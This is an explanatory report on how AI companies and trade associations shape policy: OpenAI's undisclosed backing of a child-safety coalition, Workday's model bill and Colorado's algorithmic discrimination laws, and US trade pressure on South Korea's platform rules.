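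On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require age checks, independent audits and limits on emotional manipulation. Common Sense dropped its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

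Up to this point the partnership was public. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the merged measure and welcomed OpenAI's "full support". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED what the company gained. He said that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust mattered for AI companies' "societal license" to operate.

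Other advocates objected. In February, two groups that had sponsored California AI laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, wrote to legislators that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. John Bennett, who directs the first group, complained that Common Sense had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out its former allies, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. After Common Sense met its critics that month, the measure's sponsors put it on hold and turned to the legislature. But in March, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) announced that it had joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely.

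### What the child-safety groups were told

The campaign now needed supporters whom legislators would take seriously, and the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition looked for them among child-safety groups. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the coalition, a political committee, on 8 January. On 1 April, the San Francisco Standard reported that some of the groups had not known of OpenAI's role. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) gives a detailed and hostile summary of the Standard's findings.

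The coalition's emails in February described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. In March, public affairs firms working for the coalition emailed groups to ask them to endorse general principles for children's AI safety. These emails did not mention OpenAI, and neither did the coalition's home page or membership page when the coalition launched publicly on 17 March.

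| Where a reader might look | Was OpenAI named? |
|---|---|
| Announcement of the deal, 9 January | Yes, in the headline |
| State filing, 22 January | Yes, in the committee's official name |
| Emails to child-safety groups, February | Only in small print on an attachment |
| Emails to child-safety groups, March | No |
| Coalition's home and membership pages, March | No |

Two of the 14 organisations listed at the launch resigned after learning who was paying. A third told the Standard that it learned of the connection only when the reporter called. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had declined to join after discovering OpenAI's involvement. The coalition's emails had also named state assembly members as collaborators, but their offices told the Standard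 that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

OpenAI and coalition members responded that they were "fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation", according to The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*. The statement defends the campaign's aims but does not explain why the emails left out OpenAI. OpenAI had not replied to Gizmodo's request for comment when Gizmodo published.

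Some critics suspected another motive, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, a company that sells age verification. A simpler explanation for OpenAI's support is that it had already largely met the requirement, since it estimates its users' ages with its own system.

### Legal disclosure and effective disclosure

OpenAI's sponsorship was on the public record throughout. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed with the state of California, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's official name. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI policy executive, signed the form on 22 January, almost two months before the coalition launched.

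But to find the form, someone at a child-safety group would have had to realise that the coalition was a political committee and search the state's records for it. The form lists the owners of the OpenAI subsidiary behind the committee, traced back as far as Microsoft, and does not name any of the child-safety groups. It is also easy to misread, because its title suggests a list of the coalition's members.

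A web search would have been quicker, because the deal had been in the news since January and the coalition had almost the same name as the ballot measure. But few people investigate an email that appears to come from an organisation they already trust, and even some of the publicity was confusing. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, as if the coalition had existed without it.

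OpenAI has since resumed lobbying on the subject in its own name. In August, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) cited the company's work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act as a reason to support SB 1119, but did not mention the coalition.

### When does a coalition become astroturf?

Astroturfing means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous public support. Tom Lyon, a professor at the University of Michigan, reviewed the coalition's website for the Standard and said it met the "classic definition" of the term.

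Lyon had helped write one of those definitions. In *Astroturf* (2004), he and the economist John Maxwell modelled a company that secretly pays a group with similar views to lobby when the group would not otherwise have done so. The group does not have to lie. Because lobbying takes effort, a legislator can normally infer that a group that lobbies on a bill cares about it, but a hidden subsidy makes that inference unreliable.

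Suppose a legislator thinks a child-safety bill is equally likely to be strong or weak. Independent groups endorse 80% of strong bills and 20% of weak ones, so an endorsement should raise the legislator's confidence that the bill is strong from 50% to 80%. Then a sponsor pays for a recruiting campaign, and groups endorse 60% of weak bills and still 80% of strong ones. An endorsement should now raise the legislator's confidence only to about 57%, but a legislator who doesn't know about the sponsor will still raise it to 80%.

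Lyon and Maxwell also described a "bear hug", in which a company openly pays a group to change its lobbying. The January deal looked a little like one. There is no report that OpenAI paid Common Sense, but OpenAI withdrew a competing measure and pledged money for a joint campaign, while Common Sense dropped some of its demands. A bear hug also makes the group's lobbying less informative, but legislators know to discount it. Lyon and Maxwell concluded that forcing companies to disclose secret subsidies would help legislators only to a limited extent, because companies could switch to open ones.

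The sociologist Edward Walker is less concerned about sponsorship itself. His *Grassroots for Hire* (2014) studied the consultants whom companies pay to mobilise the public. Many of the people these consultants recruit believe what they say, and Walker found that campaigns tend to work better when they recruit people with their own stake in the issue and do not hide the sponsor. He and Andrew Le later found in a survey experiment that exposing one front group can reduce trust in advocacy groups generally. If so, OpenAI's emails may also reduce trust in honest child-safety groups.

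A better test than corporate money alone is therefore whether supporters would still have signed, and whether legislators would have given their support the same weight, if the sponsor had been named at the top of the page. The January announcement easily passes this test, but the March emails fail it because two groups left as soon as they learned the sponsor's name. The other members may have already known, or cared more about the principles than about who was paying.

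The American Innovators Network, which lobbied against New York's RAISE Act, is a closer call. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. They did not hide their involvement, and plenty of startup founders do worry about AI regulation. But the bill was aimed at the largest developers, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI as well as in small companies. A legislator who heard only that a network of innovators opposed the bill would probably have pictured the small ones. (Andreessen Horowitz also funds super PACs, which spend money on elections.)

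### The AI Alliance sells seats on its policy committee

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and partners, including chipmakers, startups and universities. It promotes open-source AI, meaning models and tools that others can inspect, adapt and run. The Alliance now reports more than 200 member organisations and displays the names of ten, including IBM, its subsidiary Red Hat, Sony, Intel, Oracle and Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

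For most of its history, the Alliance was a coalition with well-known founders. It has now added a 501(c)(6) trade association, the Open Source AI Association, alongside a charity for its wider community. The split is practical because US tax law limits how much a charity can lobby but doesn't limit lobbying by a trade association in the same way.

The association's membership offer states what influence over policy a company's dues buy, which outsiders have to guess at in most associations. Platinum members, the highest tier, get a seat on the policy steering committee. Gold members get a vote for the policy committee. Large companies at the Silver level and startups in the cheapest tier get neither, though they can join working groups and attend events.

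The figure of 200 members is therefore weaker evidence of support for any particular policy. The association was still recruiting in 2026, and its membership page does not separate companies that pay dues from organisations in the wider Alliance. A university that joined in 2023 to share research may have had no part in choosing what the association asks Congress for.

The Alliance is more open about who backs it than OpenAI's coalition was. IBM and Meta are the first two names on its list, and it states that dues pay for policy work and lobbying. It warns that the "other side" is "well-organized and well-funded", but that description could also apply to the Alliance, which includes IBM, Meta and Oracle.

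The dues will pay for briefings for Congress and a proposed policy framework modelled on the Clinton administration's 1997 plan for electronic commerce, which called for industry to lead and government to avoid unnecessary restrictions. They will also pay for a "public-sign-on campaign". Readers of a letter from that campaign would see the signers' names, but might not learn that an association's staff had organised the letter.

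### The letter on open-weight models

Companies can also support open models without joining an organization. Google and OpenAI did so in July 2026 by signing a letter led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which Anthropic declined to sign.

Unlike an association's letter, this one names the companies behind it, and their interests are fairly easy to work out. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so it gains when more people can run one. Google and OpenAI have released some open-weight models but keep their most capable ones closed. They had little to lose by signing, and researchers and software developers who like open models would think better of them for it.

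Signatures call for caution because they are easy to give and commit a company only to the published text. The company could still privately ask officials for limits on Chinese open-weight models, which compete with its own products, and a reader of the letter would have no way of knowing. ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax raised the same difficulty. Records of what the signers asked for in meetings would be much better evidence than the list of names.

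Refusing to sign was harder, because it made Anthropic stand out among its competitors. Its absence is therefore good evidence that it had some objection, but not of what the objection was. Anthropic may want restrictions on open-weight models, or it may only have wanted to leave room for restrictions if a future model turns out to be dangerous.

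## How have industry groups shaped state laws on algorithmic discrimination?

A model bill is a draft law that a company or group offers to legislators. Unlike a sign-on letter, which names its signers, a model bill usually no longer names its author once a legislator introduces it. Model bills have played a large part in the American fight over algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful unequal treatment or impact caused by an automated system. Colorado passed the first broad state law on the subject in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before its duties had taken effect.

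### What makes a bill strict or lenient

Most of these bills cover "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. They put duties on both developers, such as a company that writes software to screen mortgage applications, and deployers, such as a bank that buys it.

A bill's reach depends heavily on how large a part AI must play in a decision for the bill to apply. Suppose software scores 400 job applications and a recruiter reads only the 40 with the highest scores, leaving 360 that nobody reads. The employer could still say that a human chose whom to interview, so the software was not the "controlling factor". A law that covers any system that could alter the outcome would cover this one, because the recruiter would have read a rejected applicant's application if it had scored higher.

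Legislators also have to divide duties between developers and deployers. *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* (Laufer, 2024) presented the usual industry view to state legislators. In this view, developers know how they designed and trained a tool, but they do not decide whom to hire and cannot see how each customer has set up the software. They should therefore give deployers the information they need, and deployers should notify the people affected. This division is sensible up to a point, but a deployer can't easily find a fault in a model it can't inspect, so a weak duty on the developer may leave nobody responsible for the fault.

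Many bills require an impact assessment, a company's written study of how a system could harm people and what the company has done about it. In an audit, an outsider does the study. Some bills also contain safe harbours, which protect a company that has taken certain steps. Under one kind, called a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes that a company took reasonable care if it did the required paperwork, unless the state proves otherwise.

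A bill may either let individuals sue or leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. Workday, which makes human resources software, told Fortune (2024) that private lawsuits would leave the rules to judges with little technical knowledge and produce inconsistent results. Sorelle Friedler, a professor at Haverford College who studies bias in AI, replied that suing is how Americans generally assert their rights.

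### Workday's model bill

Workday is a developer as these bills use the term, although it does not build frontier models. It says that nearly one in four American job applications passes through its platform. In early 2024, reporters obtained a confidential draft of its model bill. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found language closely matching the draft in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

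Some legislators openly acknowledged that companies had helped with their bills. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies on his. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's announcement of her bill quoted Chandler Morse, a Workday lobbyist, as being "pleased to have contributed to its development". But Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Rhode Island or Illinois. Legislators there may have copied the language from another state without knowing where it came from.

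Critics objected most to the "controlling factor" test. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, called it "a loophole that swallows the entire law". An employer could decide for itself that its software was not the controlling factor, and then would not have to tell applicants it used the software. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those where an informed human remains in charge and accountable. The distinction is real, but under Workday's draft no outside auditor would have checked which kind of decision an employer was making.

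The table compares Workday's wording with Colorado's. The second row comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) as introduced, and the third from the bill as passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the wording in the last row.

| Text | Which AI systems it covers |
|---|---|
| Workday's model bill | Those "specifically developed and marketed", or modified, to be "the controlling factor" in a decision |
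| Colorado's SB 24-205, as introduced | Those "specifically developed and marketed", or modified, to make a decision or be a "key factor" in one |
| SB 24-205, as passed | Any that make a decision, or that assist in one and could alter its outcome |
| SB 26-189, the 2026 replacement | Those that "materially influence" a decision |

Colorado's first draft shared a phrase and much of its approach with Workday's draft. The law that passed was much broader because it covered systems based on how deployers used them, regardless of what developers marketed them for.

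Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, searched for Workday's language in 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They counted a bill as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten sentences of Workday's language. Nine bills qualified: three from 2023, five from 2024 and one from early 2025. Connecticut's SB 2, which The Record had listed, had too few matching sentences, and no Colorado bill qualified.

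However, Pham and colleagues tested only the latest version of each bill, so they would have missed language that legislators copied and later removed. This probably happened in Colorado. In April 2024, CDT told a Colorado committee that key parts of the bill's first three sections followed Workday's model almost word for word. The Communications Workers of America, a union that opposes what it calls "Workday Bills", counts them in at least 11 states, including Colorado and Connecticut (*Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, 2026).

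Workday helped write California's AB 2930, Bauer-Kahan's bill, but did not control it. The bill originally used the "controlling factor" test, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). After legislators amended the bill, Workday changed its position from "endorse" to "support if amended", Pluribus News reported. The bill never became law.

### The working group led by James Maroney

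James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, led a working group of legislators from several states who wanted their AI bills to match. He had done the same for privacy laws, and several states had copied Connecticut's industry-friendly version. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that receives funding from companies, organised the AI group. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces the Colorado bill to the group and reports that the group had about 30 members when Colorado passed its law.

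A working group like this helps part-time legislators with few staff, and companies have a fair argument that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. The group is also an efficient place to lobby. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to it on 1 March 2024, and Maroney told The Record that he had considered the model bill Workday sent him.

Connecticut also set up its own AI working group in 2023, which helped shape Maroney's bill, SB 2. According to CDT, the group had four representatives of companies and their industry groups, and none from unions, civil rights groups or other organisations that represent workers and consumers.

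Maroney denied that he was promoting industry-written bills, pointing out to Fortune that the Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, had bought advertisements and built a website to defeat the legislation. But the industry was divided. A company whose customers worry about biased hiring software may want a light law to reassure them, while an association of electronics makers may expect such a law to bring only costs.

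In a letter of 24 April 2024, BSA (2024) praised much of Colorado's bill and asked for specific changes, in one case supplying replacement wording. For two of its requests, it told legislators to copy the version of Connecticut's SB 2 released the day before. Industry could therefore use any concession it won in Connecticut as an argument in Colorado. Workday belonged to BSA, as did Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, so it could reach the same legislators through its own lobbyists, its model text and its association.

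CDT, a civil society group, also used Connecticut's draft this way. It asked Colorado to adopt the draft's broader definition of "substantial factor", which determines how much AI must contribute to a decision for the law to apply.

### How Colorado passed its law in four weeks

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024. Two weeks later, the Senate Judiciary Committee adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), which replaced the bill's entire text, and then approved the bill by three votes to two. The House passed it 41 to 22 on 8 May, and the Senate gave final approval the same day.

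The written testimony from 24 April makes it possible to compare what groups wanted with what the legislature enacted.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duties on developers of general-purpose models | BSA | Granted |
| Remove the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general | BSA | Refused |
| Cover only whether people get a job, loan or service, and not its cost or terms | BSA | Mostly refused |
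| Cover any AI that could alter a decision | CDT | Granted |
| Explain unfavourable decisions to the people affected | CDT | Largely granted |
| Require independent impact assessments | CDT | Refused |
| Let individuals sue | CDT | Refused |

The first request mattered most to companies such as OpenAI and Google. Rodriguez's original bill would have required developers of general-purpose models to document their training data and disclose important design choices to companies that built products on those models. The Consumer Technology Association also objected, because such a model has too many possible uses for its developer to list. According to BSA, Connecticut had already dropped its own version of these duties, so Rodriguez may have been following Maroney rather than BSA.

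BSA also benefited from clauses that were already in the bill and that it only had to defend. The bill never let individuals sue, and BSA told the committee that it appreciated this.

Business groups disagreed about tactics on Colorado's bill. Chamber of Progress (2024) opposed it outright, as did Modugno (2024), speaking for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. The state's main business lobby wanted legislators to turn the bill into a task force, according to the Colorado Chamber's *Technology Alliance Meets During Final Weeks of Session* (2024).

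Chamber of Progress argued that it is often impossible to trace the source of a biased result, and that Colorado should strengthen its existing civil rights laws, which cover discrimination with or without AI. Strengthening those laws was a reasonable alternative to the bill. The group's warning that companies would have to reveal important business information was exaggerated, at least for high-risk systems, because the introduced bill exempted trade secrets and other confidential information from developers' disclosures about those systems.

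When a House committee heard the bill on 4 May, only one witness supported it as written, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). TechNet, the Colorado Chamber, bankers, insurers and hospitals wanted amendments, as did the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the governor's technology office. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, and the Denver Metro Chamber both opposed the bill, though probably for different reasons.

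No large AI developer testified under its own name at that hearing. The witness with the closest connection to one spoke for the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company, and she opposed the bill. TechNet's written testimony to the Senate had promoted products from Google, Meta and OpenAI as examples of responsible AI. Legislators would have heard about these companies' products but not their positions on the bill.

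### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, starting on 1 February 2026. It also listed the steps a company could take to be presumed to have used reasonable care.

Developers had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems they sold and give deployers enough information to carry out an impact assessment. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and all the deployers it knew of.

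Deployers had more duties, including running a risk management programme and completing at least one impact assessment a year for each system or group of similar systems. They had to tell people when AI would be a substantial factor in a decision about them. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision could ask to correct wrong data, and could appeal to a human where technically feasible.

A company also had a defence if it found and corrected a violation and followed a recognised risk framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework. Banks and insurers could count as compliant if they followed suitable rules from their own regulators. Both industries had lobbied the House committee for changes, so deployers with strong associations of their own did comparatively well.

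### The governor's reservations and the long delay

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to Governor Jared Polis on 10 May asking him to veto Colorado's AI bill. The Consumer Technology Association also urged him to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis in a letter it shared with The Colorado Sun (2024) that legislators had "rushed" the bill. In the same letter, it complained that people could appeal a decision simply because they disliked it.

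Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies before entering politics, signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations". He objected that discrimination law usually prohibits discriminatory conduct, whereas the bill regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent" (DLA Piper, 2024). He also criticised its "complex compliance regime". He asked legislators to amend the law before it took effect if Congress had not overridden it by then (Mayer Brown, 2024).

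Polis's statement gave industry groups nearly two years to change a law they had failed to stop. In a letter published by the American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2024), CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress joined financial companies in pressing him to keep his promise to revise the law. In June, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser announced that they would work on amendments to focus the law on developers and relieve smaller companies that used AI in ordinary business software. Deployers would have welcomed these changes more than developers would.

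In December 2024, a lawyer for the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber presented five main requests to a state task force. In *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, Champoux (2024) asked for narrower definitions and a chance for companies to correct violations before facing enforcement. Under the proposals, companies would no longer have to report discrimination on their own initiative, and the attorney general would need reasonable cause to demand their documents. People would lose their right to appeal and could report concerns to the attorney general instead. None of the requests would have abolished the duty of reasonable care.

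Chamber of Progress asked the task force to recommend, "at a minimum", a delay. Legislators did not agree on amendments in the regular 2025 session, and Rodriguez's attempt at a compromise failed within about a week. Polis then called a special session for August. Rodriguez proposed a shorter law that would have made developers share liability with deployers in some cases, but negotiations broke down over who would be liable. Legislators cut his bill, SB 25B-004, so that it only changed the starting date to 30 June 2026.

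CCIA (2025) wrote to Polis on 27 August to support the bill, saying it would allow time for a better solution. The legislature had already approved the delay, as CCIA (2025) acknowledged in its press release about the letter. The letter may have encouraged Polis to sign but cannot have affected the vote.

### The 2026 replacement

Polis convened another task force, which met for six months, considered 11 drafts and unanimously endorsed a proposal, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026). Loren Furman, the Colorado Chamber's president, said the proposal balanced the interests of businesses and consumers. Some technology groups still wanted less enforcement against developers, and some consumer advocates wanted stronger protections. Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original bill, also sponsored the resulting one, SB 26-189.

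xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court in its own name. Enterprise DNA, a data training company, reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026 and that the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the 2024 law while the replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May, with support that CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described as broad and bipartisan. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Developers and deployers still have to keep records and disclose certain information, and consumers have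 rights when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The three groups that Champoux represented got a narrower law. In one respect it was much weaker than they had asked for, because it dropped the duty of reasonable care entirely. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC criticised the legislature for removing important safety and testing requirements.

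### Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a similar bill by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, in February 2025. It was more lenient than Colorado's law because it applied mainly where an AI system's output was the "principal basis" for a decision. That standard was close to Workday's "controlling factor", and the Communications Workers of America lists Virginia among the states with a Workday bill. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094 in March, arguing that existing laws already protected consumers and that the bill would burden small companies and discourage investment.

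A bill could therefore fail even after legislators had passed it with wording that industry favoured. Maldonado told Bloomberg Government that she was not intimidated by federal threats against state AI laws, "but we also have to be practical". Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* found that legislators in several states were continuing with narrower bills.

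Connecticut, whose draft had helped shape Colorado's law, did not pass its own. The state Senate approved SB 2 by a large majority in April 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. Maroney's new bill also passed the Senate in 2025, but Lamont opposed it and the House did not pass it. In March 2026, NetChoice testified against most of SB 5, the third round of AI legislation that the industry had fought in the state.

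Texas moved furthest from Colorado's approach. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, first proposed a bill with duties of care and impact assessments much like Colorado's. In March 2025, he replaced it with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Evidence that a system affects one group worse than another is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

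A biased hiring tool shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer trains the tool on past hiring decisions, and it learns to give women lower scores although nobody wanted it to. Colorado's 2024 law would have required both the developer and the employer to take reasonable care to prevent this. Under the Texas law, the state would have to show that somebody intended it, which is a much harder case to bring. (Federal and state employment laws would still apply in both states.)

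### Was the law unworkable, or was delay the aim?

The best argument that Colorado's duties were unworkable is that companies may lack the information needed to carry them out. BSA pointed out that a developer may have no continuing relationship with a customer after a sale, and that one customer's discriminatory use of a tool may not indicate how others use it. A developer that warned every customer each time this happened would send many irrelevant notices.

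Colorado's 2024 law was less demanding than this suggests. Developers would have had to report discrimination to the attorney general and to deployers only if their own tests or a credible report from a deployer revealed it, and they would have had 90 days to do so. Many deployers would also want the warning. An adviser to America's AI Deployer Council has complained that developers don't have to tell business customers about safety incidents.

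Small companies had a stronger complaint. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of the Colorado startup Thumper AI, warned the Senate committee that the bill would treat people who adapted an existing model as developers, with duties only a large company could afford. The final law treated them as developers only if their changes created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Cerkovnik also thought the bill was too weak in places, because an employer could escape the rules by describing software that summarises CVs as performing a "narrow procedural task". The final law kept that exemption. Company founders rarely ask for loopholes to be closed, which makes his warning about costs more believable.

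Consumer and civil rights groups have reason to suspect that delay was the real aim. The Colorado Chamber wanted a task force before the law had passed, and Chamber of Progress asked for a postponement regardless of what else happened. Rodriguez's first draft would have taken effect in July 2025. The date then moved to February 2026 and later to June 2026, and the weaker replacement takes effect in January 2027. Companies therefore gained 18 months without the duties, and each postponement gave them another chance to weaken the law.

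But BSA proposed detailed amendments in April 2024, as did Champoux's clients in December, and a group that only wanted delay had little need to do that. CDT, which is outside the industry, had also asked for time, telling legislators to consult workers and consumers carefully before moving the bill. The associations probably wanted a narrower law and were content with delay while they waited for one. Delay harmed them very little, but people turned down by a biased system had to rely on older laws that were not written with AI in mind.

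### Associations, governors and Washington

Polis's doubts went beyond the associations' arguments. His main objection, that the law ignored intent, does not appear in the testimony that BSA, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress submitted in April 2024. His technology office had also asked for changes before the bill passed. His complaint about complexity was much closer to theirs, and he made it after weeks of industry lobbying, so the associations may have strengthened a view he already held.

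Three governors, drawn from both parties, resisted algorithmic discrimination laws, and all three worried about driving away business. Governors compete with other states for jobs, so they have reason to worry about this even without lobbying. But trade associations can make the risk of losing business more believable because they speak for the companies that might leave.

Federal pressure came later, beginning with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which threatened to withhold money from states with burdensome AI laws a month before Colorado's special session. An executive order that December specifically criticised Colorado's law. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the 2026 replacement to both federal scrutiny and the governor. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado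 AI Act* (2026) also cites the European Union's decision to delay parts of its own AI Act. These federal and European actions came too late to explain Polis's reservations in 2024. The court order in xAI's case also came too late to start the revision, since the task force had begun meeting by late 2025. It did, however, weaken the bargaining position of the old law's supporters.

The associations' influence is easiest to see in individual clauses, such as the duties on general-purpose models that BSA asked Colorado to remove. The end of annual impact assessments is harder to attribute to them. In 2024, BSA called these assessments an important tool for accountability, and Workday offered them as a substitute for independent audits. Deployers would have had to write most of the assessments, so they gained more than developers when the requirement ended. The Colorado Chamber, which represents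 many businesses that use AI but do not build it, also welcomed the new law more publicly than any other business group.

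## How do associations use trade policy against foreign AI and digital rules?

When a foreign country plans a law that trade associations dislike, they can ask the US government to treat the law as a trade barrier and threaten tariffs on that country's exports. Most of these requests go to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the president. In Colorado, by contrast, associations could warn that a law would drive away business but had no way to punish the state for passing it.

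### From a complaint to a tariff

Each autumn, USTR invites companies, associations and anyone else to describe foreign barriers to American trade. Its *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025), published on 15 September, set a deadline of 30 October. It listed 14 categories of barrier, which covered restrictions on cross-border data and the "abuse of competition laws". USTR asked commenters to estimate how much American exports would grow without each barrier, and to stress anything that might violate a trade agreement. It publishes the comments, but commenters can keep business secrets out of the public version.

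USTR then writes the National Trade Estimate (NTE), an inventory of foreign trade barriers, with help from other agencies and American embassies. The report is due by 31 March each year (USTR, 2026). The 2026 edition covers 63 markets, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report*. The NTE imposes no penalty, but foreign governments can see from it what Washington may raise next. USTR also keeps the complaints it leaves out, for possible use in later talks.

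CCIA (2025) listed 516 digital barriers in 61 countries in its October filing to USTR. It calls such filings "one of the primary bases" for USTR's choice of barriers. CCIA has an interest in saying so, but USTR does promise to take the comments into account.

Tariffs require a further step, usually an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. According to Digital Today's summary, the law lets the government retaliate against foreign practices that burden American commerce and that it judges unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. A practice can be "unreasonable" without breaking any trade agreement, so USTR has a lot of discretion. It can open a case itself or receive a petition, after which it has 45 days to decide whether to investigate.

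A recent manufacturing case shows the remaining steps. The case began on 11 March 2026, according to USTR's *Section 301 Investigations*. On 25 November, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had unreasonable policies that led to excess factory capacity. For South Korea, it proposed tariffs of up to 15%, including those already in force. USTR will accept comments until 5 January and hold hearings from 25 January, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). A case about digital rules would follow the same procedure.

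The tariff can fall on a different industry from the one that wanted the foreign law. If the tariff on $1 billion of Korean cars rose from 15% to 25%, importers would owe another $100 million. Korean carmakers would then have a reason to ask their government to drop a law on online platforms, even though they have no stake in the law.

Governments can also settle these disputes through clauses in trade agreements. Under a data-flow clause, a government cannot ban companies from sending data abroad, usually with exceptions for public policy. Under a source-code clause, it cannot demand a company's source code as a condition of selling in its market. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has both, though regulators can still demand code for a specific investigation. A law that required routine inspection of an AI model's code before release might therefore conflict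 with a source-code clause. Other deals commit a government not to impose a digital services tax, a levy on the revenue of large online companies.

### South Korea's platform bills

In December 2023, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the country's competition authority, proposed a Platform Competition Promotion Act with "ex ante" rules, which would have bound the largest platforms before a regulator had proved any abuse. Within about two months, the US Chamber publicly warned Korea against rushing the bill, according to a footnote in a House Judiciary Committee report on Korea. Korean legislators gave up comprehensive ex ante rules in late 2024, but narrower bills took their place.

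In March 2025, the Coalition of Services Industries asked USTR to urge Korea to "withdraw both ex-ante and ex-post proposals", according to The Korea Times' *US industry group calls on USTR to urge Korea retract online platform* (2025). This would have ruled out both new rules that apply in advance and new penalties afterwards. The Consumer Technology Association had separately accused the KFTC of targeting American companies. The KFTC sent Korea's trade ministry a rebuttal of the filing before the NTE came out, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

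In the 2025 National Trade Estimate, the US Trade Representative expressed concern that the Korea Fair Trade Commission's proposal could fall disproportionately on large American technology companies, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Why South Korea Should Pursue a Digital Trade Deal with the U.S.* (2025). The institute files its publications under the US law on foreign agents. In April, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) urged Seoul to use a 90-day pause in tariffs to bring its digital rules closer to American ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *US CCIA Urges South Korea to Adjust 'Digital Regulations' as Non-Tariff Barriers*.

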